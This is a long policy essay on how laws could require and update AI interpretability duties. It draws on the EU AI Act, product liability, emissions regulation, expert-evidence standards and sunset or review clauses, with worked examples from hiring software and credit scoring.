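A law requiring interpretability tests would have to say what problems to look for, what tool to use and what result should stop a release. If it named sparse autoencoders, companies might still be running them years after researchers had moved on. If it required only "a scan", a company could choose a tool that never found anything. Amodei preferred instead to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before releasing a model. Companies could then learn from one another, and outsiders could see which were being more careful.

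Amodei has an interest in the answer because his company would have to obey any such mandate. But he doesn't oppose strict rules in general. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that by June 2026 he wanted mandatory testing for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and a legal power for the government to block dangerous deployments. His earlier objection doesn't apply to these proposals, because a legislature can require a company to test whether its model helps people make weapons without saying how to look inside it.

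Others think a duty to explain algorithms can come before the methods for doing so, because it gives people a reason to invent them. In *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Deeks (2019) argues that judges who demand explanations will spur the development of new methods. She considers the GDPR one reason for researchers' progress in the years before she wrote. She prefers that courts develop the requirements case by case rather than that legislators set one standard, partly because judges are more likely to ask for something feasible that suits the people involved. She accepts that explanations can reduce accuracy and cost money, and may expose trade secrets.

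Credit scoring is an example of a legal duty leading to a technical method. US lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit, and the credit bureau Equifax (2018) described explaining outcomes as the fundamental challenge in using neural networks. That year it launched NeuroDecision, a way of building networks that could meet the requirement.

*Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*, by McBurnett, Turner and colleagues at Equifax (2021), explains how NeuroDecision works. In an ordinary network, a factor can influence the score through many paths, some raising it and others lowering it. NeuroDecision constrains the training so that each factor's combined effect always goes in the direction seen in the data. For example, an extra missed payment would never raise anyone's score. The lender can then tell an applicant which factors lowered her score the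 most, as it could with a scoring table.

McBurnett and colleagues compared these reasons with those from a simpler stand-in model for the same people. The reasons differed, or only their order did, for 95% of consumers. One person had lost the most points for debts in collection, but the stand-in's top reason was how much of her card limit she was using, which wasn't among the network's top four. McBurnett and colleagues also report that unconstrained networks predicted defaults less well than NeuroDecision within a few months of deployment. These are a company's figures about its own product.

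Still, the example supports Deeks, because a legal duty gave a company a commercial reason to solve a technical problem. But Equifax solved it by constraining its network to make it easier to explain, not by finding a way to read unconstrained networks. Its solution also needs factors whose effects have a known direction, and the effect of a word in an applicant's letter or a dot on a lung scan has no known direction. For decades before NeuroDecision, lenders could comply with the duty by using scoring tables. A company ordered to scan a large language model in 2027 would have no similar alternative.

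The GDPR's influence is less encouraging. One method that researchers proposed with it in mind was the counterfactual explanation, and companies that can satisfy a court with one have little reason to pay for a tool that examines the model's internals. A duty to explain creates demand for whatever explanations judges and regulators accept, so it will produce faithful ones only if judges and regulators can recognise them. They can't yet do so for scans of large models, so Amodei has the stronger argument for now. Governments could meanwhile create demand by preferring interpretable systems when they buy AI, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* proposes.

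### Companies that would rather not know

A duty can also give companies a reason to keep their models opaque. *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits* (Lambin and Raizonville, 2022) shows when this happens in a mathematical model with one company and one regulator.

The company's algorithm may do something harmful, such as discriminate. The company chooses how explainable to make the algorithm and how hard to work at preventing harm. The regulator chooses how often to audit, weighing the cost of audits against the harm they prevent. The company wants to minimise the sum of three costs:

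- changing how explainable the algorithm is
- checking the algorithm and preventing misconduct
- the expected fine, which is the chance of misconduct × the chance of an audit × the chance that the audit detects the misconduct × the fine

Companies may spend less on finding and fixing problems in an explainable model, but explainability may also help the regulator find those problems. Suppose a lender's model has a 20% chance of discriminating unlawfully. The regulator audits half of all lenders, an audit has a 40% chance of detecting discrimination, and the fine is £10 million, so the expected fine is £400,000. A more explainable model would save the lender £200,000 on internal checks but raise an audit's chance of detecting discrimination to 90%. If nothing else changed, the expected fine would rise to £900,000 and the lender would be £300,000 worse off. The lender would be better off only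 if it used what it learned about the model to cut the chance of discrimination below about 13%.

Lambin and Raizonville's main result is that audits always encourage companies to invest in explainability if explainability doesn't affect how well the audits work. But if it makes audits much more effective, companies may deliberately make their algorithms harder to understand. The published version, *From Black Box to Glass Box* (2025), warns that audits may then lead to more black boxes.

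They illustrate this with a fine four times as large as the harm to society. If the regulator detects half of all misconduct in an ordinary model, their formula implies that the company will invest in explainability only if a fully explainable model would raise the detection rate by less than 12.5 percentage points. If the regulator detects only 20%, the limit is 0.8 points. Companies therefore have the strongest reason to keep their models opaque when the regulator detects little misconduct in ordinary models but would detect much more in explainable ones. If the regulator can't detect any misconduct in ordinary models, it doesn't audit, and the company invests in neither explainability nor compliance.

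Requiring companies to disclose how explainable their models are can help or hurt. The regulator may audit a company with an explainable model less often, because that company probably behaves well. But it may audit the company more often, because the audit is more likely to succeed, and companies that expect this will invest less in explainability. Disclosure backfires this way when fines are small and explainability helps auditors a lot but hardly reduces the company's own costs. Amodei's disclosure proposal could have the same problem if regulators used the disclosures to decide which companies to audit.

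Where audits backfire, Lambin and Raizonville suggest either leaving companies alone or setting a minimum standard of explainability. They admit that such a standard would require a precise way to measure explainability, so Amodei's objection applies to it.

The model is theoretical, and its results depend heavily on some of its assumptions. It assumes that the regulator has to prove misconduct. Lambin and Raizonville note that companies would have much more reason to invest in explainability if they had to prove their innocence instead. The EU's Product Liability Directive goes some way towards this by letting courts presume a defect when a company withholds evidence. The model also assumes that an audit never accuses an innocent company. Current tools for reading language models sometimes produce false findings, so a well-behaved company might keep its model opaque to avoid a false accusation.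 Finally, the model assumes that making an algorithm more explainable always has a drawback, which Rudin would dispute for tabular data.

### Ten years under three laws

A simple calculation with invented numbers can compare the harm from the two mistakes. Suppose a good tool for reading models arrives after exactly five years with probability p, and otherwise doesn't arrive within ten. Each year in which the law doesn't match the science counts as 1 unit of harm to society.

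A frozen law always assumes opacity. It costs nothing until the tool arrives and 1 unit a year after that. An immediate mandate requires companies to read their models from the start, so it costs 1 unit a year until the tool arrives. An adjusting law starts by assuming opacity and changes two years after the tool arrives. Monitoring the science for it costs 0.1 units a year.

| Law | Loss if the tool arrives | Loss if it doesn't | Average loss | Average if p = 0.5 |
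|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 5 | 0 | 5p | 2.5 |
| Immediate mandate | 5 | 10 | 10 − 5p | 7.5 |
| Adjusting | 3 | 1 | 1 + 2p | 2.0 |

At even odds, the adjusting law does slightly better than the frozen law, but it would lose that advantage if it took three years to react instead of two. It does better only if p is more than one in three, because otherwise the monitoring costs more than it is likely to save.

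It could also respond to a bad tool. Suppose that when no good tool arrives, there is a 30% chance that officials accept a bad one in year five and rely on it for the remaining five years, at a loss of 1 a year. This adds 0.5 × 0.3 × 5 = 0.75 to the average loss, which rises to 2.75. The frozen law's average loss is now lower, at 2.5. The two would be equal if officials had a 20% chance of accepting a bad tool.

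The 20% figure is based on the assumption that a year of trusting a bad tool does as much harm as a year of ignoring a good one. If trusting the bad tool does ten times as much harm, as it could when officials lift safeguards on a powerful model, the laws tie at 2%. An adjusting law for such models therefore needs a very demanding test for new tools, even if the test delays some good ones.

The mandate does badly partly because the calculation leaves out Deeks's argument that a duty can speed up invention. Including that effect helps, but the mandate would still need to produce a good tool after one year about 90% of the time to beat the adjusting law's original score of 2.0.

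The mandate's score depends much more on what companies can do while they wait. If a lender can switch to a scoring table that is nearly as good as its network, the loss from an unmet duty to explain might be 0.1 a year instead of 1. At even odds, the mandate's average loss would fall from 7.5 to 0.75, and it would do better than both other laws. The loss would still be far larger for a model that reads scans or writes text, because the company has no readable model to switch to.

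## Can a legal duty tighten by itself as the science improves?

Legislators who don't want to rely on progress in interpretability can write a duty that becomes stricter as researchers learn more. One option is a technology-neutral duty, which requires a result and leaves the method open. For example, a law might require a recruiter to be able to tell when hiring software has scored an applicant wrongly. As tools improve, companies have fewer excuses for failing to do this. A state-of-the-art clause goes further by tying the duty to the best methods recognised at the time it is applied, so companies have to achieve more as methods improve. In both cases, somebody has to decide that a new method is good enough to count before the duty becomes stricter.

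### A reactor near a farm

The classic analysis of such wording is in the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). In 1972, officials granted the first permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, designed to produce more nuclear fuel than it uses. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". An appeal court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for such reactors and referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

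The judges upheld the Atomic Energy Act's reference to the state of science and technology and compared it with two milder standards. If a statute refers to generally recognised technical rules, officials only have to find out what most practitioners think, which is fairly easy but lags behind the technology. If it refers to the state of the art, a method can count before practitioners generally accept it, but officials and judges have to assess the method themselves. The Act's standard demands even more. In the full German judgment, the judges explain that if scientists consider a precaution necessary and engineers can't yet provide it, the authority must refuse the licence.

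Suppose that in 2029 researchers publish a tool that reliably shows why a hiring model gave an applicant a low score. By 2031 several software companies use it successfully, and by 2034 most engineers in the field regard it as normal. A law that refers to generally recognised rules would require the tool from 2034. A law that refers to the state of the art would require it from about 2031, and one that refers to science and technology would require it from 2029. Under this last and strictest wording, if scientists agreed before 2029 that nobody could use such a model safely without knowing the reasons for its scores, the authority would have to keep it off the market until someone invented the tool. That may be right for a nuclear reactor, but it would be harsh for software that sorts CVs.

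The Court thought that rigid rules would be a "regression at the expense of safety", because they would hold back better safeguards. It accepted that vague terms leave officials and courts to settle what parliament hasn't. Officials ultimately decided what happened at Kalkar. Builders finished the reactor in 1985, but the state government never let it start, and the federal government gave up on it in 1991.

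### Hiring software under the AI Act

Under Article 8 of the AI Act, high-risk systems must meet the Act's requirements, taking into account their purpose and "the generally acknowledged state of the art". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the July 2026 amendment did not change this wording or Articles 13 and 14. The amendment only postponed the duties, which now start on 2 December 2027 for hiring software.

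The words "generally acknowledged" make the clause weaker than it sounds. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) defines the state of the art as capability "accepted as good practice in technology", which need not include research still at an experimental stage. This definition is close to what the Kalkar judges called generally recognised rules, so a hiring company might not have to use the 2029 tool until closer to 2034 than 2031.

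Suppose a language model reads CVs and scores each applicant out of 100, and a recruiter interviews the top 40 of 300. The table shows roughly what the Act would require of the system's seller if the postponed duties already applied, and what it would require once a reliable tool was in general use.

| Provision | With the methods of late 2026 | Once a reliable tool is in general use |
|---|---|---|
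| Article 8: the "generally acknowledged state of the art" | The seller tests for errors and bias, for instance by changing one fact in a CV and rerunning it. | An authority can treat the tool as normal practice and read the other articles more strictly. |
| Article 13(1): "sufficiently transparent" for the recruiter to interpret the output | The seller explains what a score means and how accurate it is. | The seller probably has to show what drove each score. |
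| Article 13(3): instructions describe explanation features "where applicable" | If the system has no such features, the seller has nothing to describe. | The same, unless the seller adds some. |
| Article 14(4): the overseer can interpret the output, considering the "tools and methods available" | The recruiter gets training, and perhaps a way to rerun a CV. | The recruiter gets the tool, if that is proportionate. |

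The line about explanation features doesn't tighten, because it only makes sellers describe the features they have. A seller can save itself some work by leaving them out. Article 14 may tighten soonest, because a tool can be "available" before the whole trade acknowledges it. But the article mentions tools only as an example and requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate". Article 9 can also tighten, because sellers must design out risks as far as is "technically feasible". If a tool could reveal that a model penalises career breaks, a seller would find it harder to excuse not fixing the problem.

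The seller of hiring software assesses its own compliance, without an outside inspector. A national authority can ask for proof later, and a court can overrule the authority. Usually, though, nobody has challenged the seller's view of the state of the art, so that view sets the standard in practice.

Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment, a company that lawfully sells the first copy of a system before the duties start can keep selling the same design without meeting them. Hiring software launched in November 2027 could still be sold under this exemption in 2035, regardless of what researchers had invented since. A significant change to the design ends the exemption. Companies update language models often, so many systems will probably lose it quickly, but it gives sellers a reason to delay updates.

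The same amendment has a stricter state-of-the-art clause where it explains the ban on apps that create fake nude images. A company's safeguards are adequate if they match state-of-the-art measures and also "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images. A company therefore can't defend poor safeguards by showing that other companies' are no better. A similar rule for hiring software would require explanations that were both the best available and correct. It would be harder to enforce, though, because an unfaithful explanation is much harder to spot than a nude image.

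### Three years and five months

Before selling a system, companies learn what "sufficiently transparent" means mainly from harmonised standards, technical documents that private standards organisations write at the Commission's request. Under Article 40, if a system follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the Act's requirements covered by that standard. The standard therefore fixes the meaning of the Act's flexible words, at least until someone revises the standard.

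According to the Council of the European Union, the Commission first asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for standards in May 2023, and they were supposed to finish by April 2025. They published the first standard in July 2026, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced. It covers quality management, meaning how a company organises its own procedures and checks. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that the standard became applicable on 14 October 2026, three years and five months after the request.

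The standard on human oversight, which matters more for interpretability, is still a draft. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists the draft's contents, and the part on interpreting outputs takes up about one of nearly thirty pages. If a revision took as long as the first standard, a tool the industry accepted in January 2030 wouldn't appear in a standard until June 2033. In the earlier calculation with invented numbers, a three-year delay was enough, at even odds, to cancel an adjusting law's advantage over a frozen one.

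Standards organisations can work faster, but this can delay corrections. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided that some AI standards could skip the final vote if the first round of consultation went well. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary, and explains that comments from the consultation then wait for the next version. A draft that relies on an outdated explanation method might therefore be published even if an expert points out the problem during the consultation.

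A standard is less tied to current methods if it sets a test instead of naming a method. In its request, the Commission describes harmonised standards as "technology-neutral and performance-based" and asks for a range of technical options. For example, a standard could require that recruiters using the system catch at least 80 of 100 errors that testers had planted in its scores. A seller could meet this with SHAP, a natural language autoencoder or a scoring table, and the committee could later raise the number to 90. Noticing wrong scores isn't quite the same as knowing why the model gave them, but a seller would find it hard to pass the test with explanations that were merely plausible.

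### What nobody could have discovered

The EU's Product Liability Directive also refers to the state of the science, but in a defence for companies. The Directive does not cover discrimination in hiring, so the missed lung nodule is a better example. Article 10 helps the patient with presumptions, while Article 11 lets the manufacturer avoid liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge when the company put the product on the market or while it still controlled the product.

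The company's own ignorance is irrelevant, because the Court of Justice held in *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997) that the most advanced knowledge counts, as long as it was accessible. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, said that a European manufacturer might not be expected to find, for example, research published only in Chinese in a local journal in Manchuria. Interpretability researchers mostly publish in English on the internet, so a software company could hardly claim that their work was inaccessible.

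The defence depends on whether anyone could discover the defect, and people can discover a defect without being able to explain it. If tests show that the software misses 30 of every 100 nodules on one make of scanner, the company can't use the defence, even if nobody knows why it happens. An English court narrowed the defence further in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001). Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions when doctors knew that some blood was infected but couldn't tell which bags. The judge held that the defence doesn't cover a known risk, even when nobody can find it in the individual product. A court that followed this ruling might reject the defence if the company knew that networks like its own sometimes fail without warning. The defence is more likely to succeed for a rare failure that no reasonable test would have revealed.

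Suppose the software ignores tissue next to a rare type of metal implant. The company sells it in 2027, when no test set includes a patient with that implant. In 2029, researchers publish a tool that would have revealed the problem, and in 2031 the software misses a nodule beside an implant. If the company was still supplying updates in 2029, the software was under its control when the problem became discoverable, so it loses the defence even if it never tried the tool. If it had given up all control in 2028, only what was known by then would count, and the defence would probably succeed.

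Better interpretability therefore narrows this defence without anyone amending the Directive. It also gives companies a reason to look inside their models, because they cannot rely on the defence if others could have found what they missed. The effect will vary between countries, since the Directive lets member states exclude the defence in some circumstances. Finland and Luxembourg had already excluded it under the old directive.

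### Chimneys and exhaust pipes

Since 1996, EU law has required large industrial plants to base their pollution controls on the "best available techniques", which must be affordable for the industry as well as effective. Governments, companies and environmental groups exchange data on what the best plants achieve, and the Commission publishes the results in reference documents. At first these documents only guided the officials who write permits. The Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010 made their conclusions binding and gave existing plants four years to comply with each new set of conclusions.

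The Commission published a reference document on large power stations in 2006 and binding conclusions in 2017, which plants had to comply with by 2021. The Directive itself limited sulphur dioxide from the biggest existing coal plants to 200 milligrams per cubic metre of gas. The 2017 conclusions lowered the limit to a yearly average of 130 for the most common type of boiler. Sulphur dioxide from the EU's large combustion plants fell by more than four-fifths between 2004 and 2020, though older fixed limits and coal plant closures account for much of that.

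So the duty did tighten without a new directive, but officials and companies took 15 years to go from one document to compliance with the next. Poland also challenged the voting procedure in court, and in January 2021 the EU's General Court annulled the conclusions but left them in effect while the Commission adopted them again. The conclusions give a range of acceptable emissions, so permit writers had some freedom too. The Commission found that permit writers chose the loosest permitted value at least three-quarters of the time, and a 2024 revision requires them to set the strictest limits a plant can achieve.

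The US Congress was much less patient. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by the 1975 model year, and 90% less nitrogen oxides by 1976, though no carmaker then knew how to do this for ordinary cars. The Environmental Protection Agency allowed an extra year in 1973, after a court made it reconsider an earlier refusal, and Congress later allowed more. But most new American cars had catalytic converters from the 1975 model year. The hydrocarbon standard applied from 1980 and the carbon monoxide standard from 1981. Congress loosened the nitrogen oxides target in 1977, and the original figure took effect 18 years late, in 1994.

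The Clean Air Act is better evidence than credit scoring for Deeks's argument that a legal duty can speed up invention, because carmakers had no equivalent of the readable scoring tables that lenders could fall back on. But Congress could state its demand in grams per mile, and any properly equipped laboratory could measure whether a car complied. Explanations have no such unit. VDE, a German association of electrical engineers, cites a definition of explainability as the "level of understanding how the AI-based system came up with a given result", which a legislature can't sensibly order companies to increase by 90%. The Act's deadlines also slipped whenever carmakers couldn't meet them, so anyone who copies it should expect delays and decide in advance who may grant them.

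### Expert witnesses

American courts have used both a general-acceptance test and a more flexible test for scientific evidence. In *Frye* (1923), a court refused to admit the results of an early lie detector because scientists in the field didn't generally accept it. Many courts adopted this test, which resembles the standard the Kalkar judges called "generally recognised rules".

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), two families blamed a morning sickness drug, Bendectin, for their children's birth defects. Their experts had reanalysed published studies in a way that other scientists hadn't accepted, so the lower courts excluded the evidence. The Supreme Court ruled that scientific evidence no longer needed general acceptance to be admitted in federal courts. Judges should also consider factors such as whether anyone has tested the method and how often it is wrong. This let judges admit a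 good method before most scientists in the field had accepted it, but it also required them to evaluate the science themselves.

The families still lost, because an appeal court applied the new test in 1995 and excluded their evidence again. The change of wording may also have mattered less than people expected. In 2005, the legal scholars Edward Cheng and Albert Yoon compared states and found no evidence that the choice between the two tests made a practical difference. In criminal cases, many judges hardly applied the new test to familiar methods. A National Research Council committee reported in 2009 that, apart from DNA analysis, no forensic method had been rigorously shown to link evidence to one person consistently and with high certainty, but courts went on admitting bite-mark evidence. In 2023, thirty years after *Daubert*, rule-makers amended the federal rule to stress that whoever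 calls an expert must show that the evidence is probably reliable.

Suppose an American applicant claims that hiring software rejected her because she is a woman, and her expert uses a natural language autoencoder to show that the model had detected her sex. Under *Frye* she would probably fail, because researchers disagree about how far to trust such tools. Under *Daubert* the judge would ask for the error rate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of false claims, which would count against her. Rerunning her CV with a man's name would be much safer evidence. If a later tool were wrong only 2% of the time, a judge could admit its results under *Daubert* before the whole field accepted it. A flexible standard is supposed to adapt in this way, but the bite-mark cases suggest that judges may not look closely enough at a tool once they are used to it.

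### Who sets the standard

A company can reasonably complain that a flexible standard is vague. It may invest in one explanation method and learn from a court two years later that it should have used another. The Kalkar judges replied that people have to put up with some uncertainty if the alternative is impractical rules or none. That argument is more convincing as a defense of a regulator's order to improve a product than of a large fine. An authority can reduce the uncertainty and still let the standard change by announcing which tools it will expect from a certain date and giving companies time to adopt them, as the EU does with power stations.

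Vague wording also lets authorities in different countries demand different things. The July amendment to the AI Act warns of "divergent interpretation and uneven application" if standards and guidance arrive late. But precise rules still need enforcement. European and American limits on car emissions were exact numbers, yet Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that cheated on the tests before American regulators exposed it in 2015.

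Large companies may benefit because they can spread the cost of a new tool over more customers. If adapting the tool to a hiring system costs €2 million, a seller with 10,000 customers pays €200 per customer, and a seller with 50 pays €40,000. The amendment gives smaller companies simpler forms, but they must still meet the required "degree of rigour", so they save on paperwork but not on the tool. Article 25 may help them more. It requires a company that supplies a model for use in a high-risk system to agree in writing to provide the information and technical access the seller needs, again based on the generally acknowledged state of the art. If the supplier adapted the tool once for its model, every small seller that rents the model could use it.

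The hardest objection to answer is that companies set the standard for themselves. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that AI standard-setting was "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". The European Commission replied that it reviews every standard before giving it legal effect, and that governments and the European Parliament can object afterwards. Seven Commission officials follow the committee's work, but they don't vote or draft. The Commission had also told the group that it held no documents showing which organisations the experts belonged to. Outsiders can comment on drafts, though reading the one on human oversight costs at least €105.20, according to DIN.

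The Commission's controls don't address the main difficulty, because the Commission accepts that it can't interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the legal requirements. Whether an interpretability tool is good enough to include is largely a technical matter. Companies that don't want to pay for a tool can also stop it from becoming "generally acknowledged" by not using it.

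A court faced a similar question after two tugs lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey in 1928. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed forecasts that would have led careful captains to take shelter on the way, as other tugs did. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) the judge Learned Hand held the owners liable because a whole trade may have "unduly lagged" in adopting useful devices. Radios were cheap and plainly worked, so the case was easier to decide than a dispute about activations would be. A judge could treat an interpretability tool the same way once it was equally cheap and reliable, but Article 8 of the AI Act makes this harder by referring to what people in the field generally acknowledge. If legislators want judges to be able to require more than the industry's usual practice, they could start by deleting "generally acknowledged"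 from that article.

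## Do review dates, expiry dates and triggers keep a law up to date?

In 1986 the US Congress passed the Stored Communications Act, which sets out when investigators can obtain people's email from the companies that store it. They need a search warrant for an unopened message up to 180 days old. For older messages a grand jury subpoena is enough, as Lee and Marsh explain in *Sixth Circuit Requires Warrants for Production of All Stored Electronic Communications* (2011). Prosecutors can generally issue such a subpoena without convincing a judge that they will find evidence of a crime.

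The 180-day limit seemed sensible at the time. Storage was expensive, people usually downloaded their messages, and most email services kept copies for only a few months. A House committee reasoned that anything a provider held for longer resembled an ordinary business record. But storage became cheap, and in 2004 Google launched Gmail with a free gigabyte of storage per user, so people could keep everything. Investigators could then get years of someone's old email more easily than last week's. ITIF (2010), a technology think tank, pointed out that a message's privacy could also depend on whether it was on its owner's computer or with a provider.

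In 2010, an appeal court found this part of the Act unconstitutional, after investigators had obtained about 27,000 of the supplement seller Steven Warshak's emails without a warrant (*Sixth Circuit Holds Probable Cause Warrant Required for Private Email*, 2011). The ruling binds federal courts in only four states, but large email companies began to insist on warrants everywhere. The court still let prosecutors use Warshak's emails, because the investigators had relied on the Act in good faith.

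Congress has never updated the text. The Congressional Research Service's *Stored Communications Act* describes bills from 2015 that would have required a warrant for email of any age. The House passed one of them in 2016 by 419 votes to 0, but the Senate never voted on it. PolicyRisk's *Stored Communications Act* still listed the 180-day rule as current law in May 2026, 40 years after Congress wrote it.

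The court could act only because the US constitution protects people against unreasonable government searches. A loan applicant usually has no constitutional right to reasons from a private bank. If legislators let banks withhold reasons because nobody can read neural networks, and researchers then learn to read them, judges may have no grounds to change the rule.

### If nobody acts

Legislators can write dates into a law so that they don't neglect it later. A review clause requires an authority to re-examine the law by a certain date, while a sunset clause makes a rule expire on a certain date unless legislators renew it. Legislators can also give officials the power to update details without a new law.

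| Provision | What happens | Next date | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 112(1) | The Commission checks the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. | Every year | The lists stay the same. |
| AI Act, Article 112(3) | The Commission reports on the whole Act and can propose amendments. | 2 August 2029, then every four years | The Act stays the same. |
| AI Act, Article 97 | The Commission can amend certain details itself. | The power runs until 1 August 2029 | The power continues for another five years. |
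| California's SB 53 | The Department of Technology recommends changes to three definitions. | 1 January 2027, then every year | The definitions stay the same. |
| EU Code of Practice | The AI Office reviews the Code. | By July 2027, then at least every two years | The Code stays the same. |

The European Commission's *Article 112*, the official text of the review clause, doesn't require anyone to check whether people can interpret models yet. The Commission must propose amendments "if necessary", taking developments in technology into account, so it can consider interpretability but doesn't have to. By contrast, the clause specifically requires the Commission to report by August 2028 on progress towards standards for energy-efficient general-purpose models.

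The review dates can also be badly timed. Suppose a reliable tool for interpreting hiring models appears in January 2030. The general report of August 2029 would be too early to cover it, and the next one is due in August 2033. If the Commission then proposed an amendment, and legislators took as long over it as they did over the AI Act, the new duty would become law in December 2036. The Commission can propose an amendment sooner, but the review clause wouldn't require it to.

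A company's duties under California's SB 53 depend on the law's definitions. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and that the heaviest duties fall on developers with revenues above $500 million a year. The Department of Technology can only recommend new figures to the legislature. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that smaller companies' models may one day pose a catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time", but the legislature would still have to recognize the risk and pass that legislation.

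The Code of Practice is easier to change because it is voluntary. According to the European Commission, the AI Office can arrange formal updates in response to new technology or new risks. If researchers invented a good way to examine frontier models, the AI Office could try to add it to the Code fairly quickly, but companies wouldn't have to sign the new version.

Delegation is the quickest way to change binding rules. Under Article 97, as amended by the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), the Commission adopts a delegated act and sends it to the Parliament and the Council. The act takes effect unless one of them objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. Either can also revoke the Commission's delegated power at any time.

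One of these powers, in Article 11, lets the Commission respond to technical progress by changing the list of technical documents that sellers of high-risk systems must prepare. The list already includes "the general logic of the AI system". The Commission could probably add evidence about which parts of a network drive its scores, once such evidence can be produced reliably. It could not rewrite the duties on transparency and human oversight in Articles 13 and 14, or the right to an explanation in Article 86, because Article 97 doesn't cover them.

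### Six days to spare

The 2026 amendment to the AI Act shows that legislators can revise a law quickly and that the revision may postpone protection. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) calls it the first substantive amendment to the Act. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for hiring software and similar systems were due to start. It delayed those duties by 16 months, and the duties for AI in products such as medical devices by a year.

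The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) attributes the delay to late standards and to countries being slow to appoint authorities and inspectors. Neither reason has to do with whether people could interpret the models. The Commission estimated that its proposals would save up to €433 million, but it didn't prepare an impact assessment because, it said, there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared".

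The same proposal contained a trigger clause, a provision that starts, changes or ends a duty when a stated test is met. According to Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, the high-risk duties would have started six or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that companies had the standards or guidance they needed. If it never did, the duties would have started on backstop dates. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* warned that this left businesses with a "moving target", because the Commission could start the six- or 12-month period early.

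The Parliament agreed that companies needed more certainty. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that members voted 569 to 45 for a position with fixed dates, and A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that the final text replaced the trigger with fixed delays. The fixed dates, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, are the same as the Commission's backstops, so removing the trigger gave companies certainty mainly by preventing the duties from starting earlier.

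The amendment also made the Act stricter by adding the ban on apps that create fake nude images. Its preamble mentions the yearly review of banned practices, so the review clause may have helped. But the ban wasn't among the measures the Commission listed in November 2025, and the Parliament called for it after such apps had spread, so it would be hard to show that the review clause caused the change.

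### Five reports and one amendment

The review clause in the EU's first Product Liability Directive has a longer record. From 1985 it required the Commission to report every five years and to propose changes if necessary. The Commission published five reports between 1995 and 2018. In that time legislators amended the Directive only once, in 1999, when mad cow disease led them to extend it to farm produce. The last report did help to prepare the 2024 Directive, though.

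In a broader study of the Commission's reviews in 2016, Ellen Mastenbroek, Stijn van Voorst and Anne Meuwese found that the Commission had evaluated only some of the legislation it should have, and that the quality of the evaluations varied a lot. In 2019, van Voorst and Pieter Zwaan found that the Commission often didn't use these evaluations when it prepared new laws. Neither study shows what would have happened without reviews, since legislators might have changed some of the same laws anyway.

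Sunset clauses should be more effective, because a rule lapses unless its supporters act to renew it. Between 1976 and 1981, 36 US states passed laws that would close agencies on a set date unless legislators renewed them. In a 1990 survey, the political scientist Richard Kearney found that about a dozen of these states had repealed or suspended their sunset laws, partly because the reviews took so much work. Texas kept its system, and its legislators have abolished around 40 agencies outright after reviews and reorganised many more.

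Congress has used expiry dates for surveillance powers, with mixed results. It attached them to 16 provisions of the Patriot Act of 2001, and in 2006 it made 14 permanent. The government used one of the other two to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. That power lapsed on 1 June 2015, and the next day Congress replaced it with a version that banned bulk collection. Edward Snowden's leaks two years earlier had turned many people against the programme, but the expiry date gave its opponents a vote they might not otherwise have got.

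An expiry date can also become a formality. According to the Congressional Budget Office, Congress spent more than $500 billion in 2024 on activities whose legal authorisation had expired. Legislators had set the dates to make themselves reconsider the programmes, but found it easier to keep funding them.

This evidence suggests that the most important choice is which rule should expire. Suppose a law exempts lenders from giving reasons if their models pass a yearly test. If the exemption expires in 2032, lenders have to persuade legislators that they still can't explain their models, and they are well placed to provide the evidence. If a protection expires instead, such as a duty to have a person check each refusal, lenders benefit from any delay in renewing it, and refused applicants have to organise to save it. An expiry date therefore works better on an exemption than on a protection,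 at least when the people the exemption harms are less organised than the companies it helps.

A fixed date still can't adjust to the pace of the science. If the excuse expires in 2032 and the tool arrives in 2028, applicants wait four years longer than necessary. If the tool hasn't arrived by 2032, legislators have to either renew the excuse or impose a duty that nobody can meet.

### What an audit would have to show

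A trigger could avoid this problem by starting the duty when the tool works, but legislators would have to define "works". They could start with *What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. It sets eight requirements, covering four stages of work, for audits that examine a model's internal parts.

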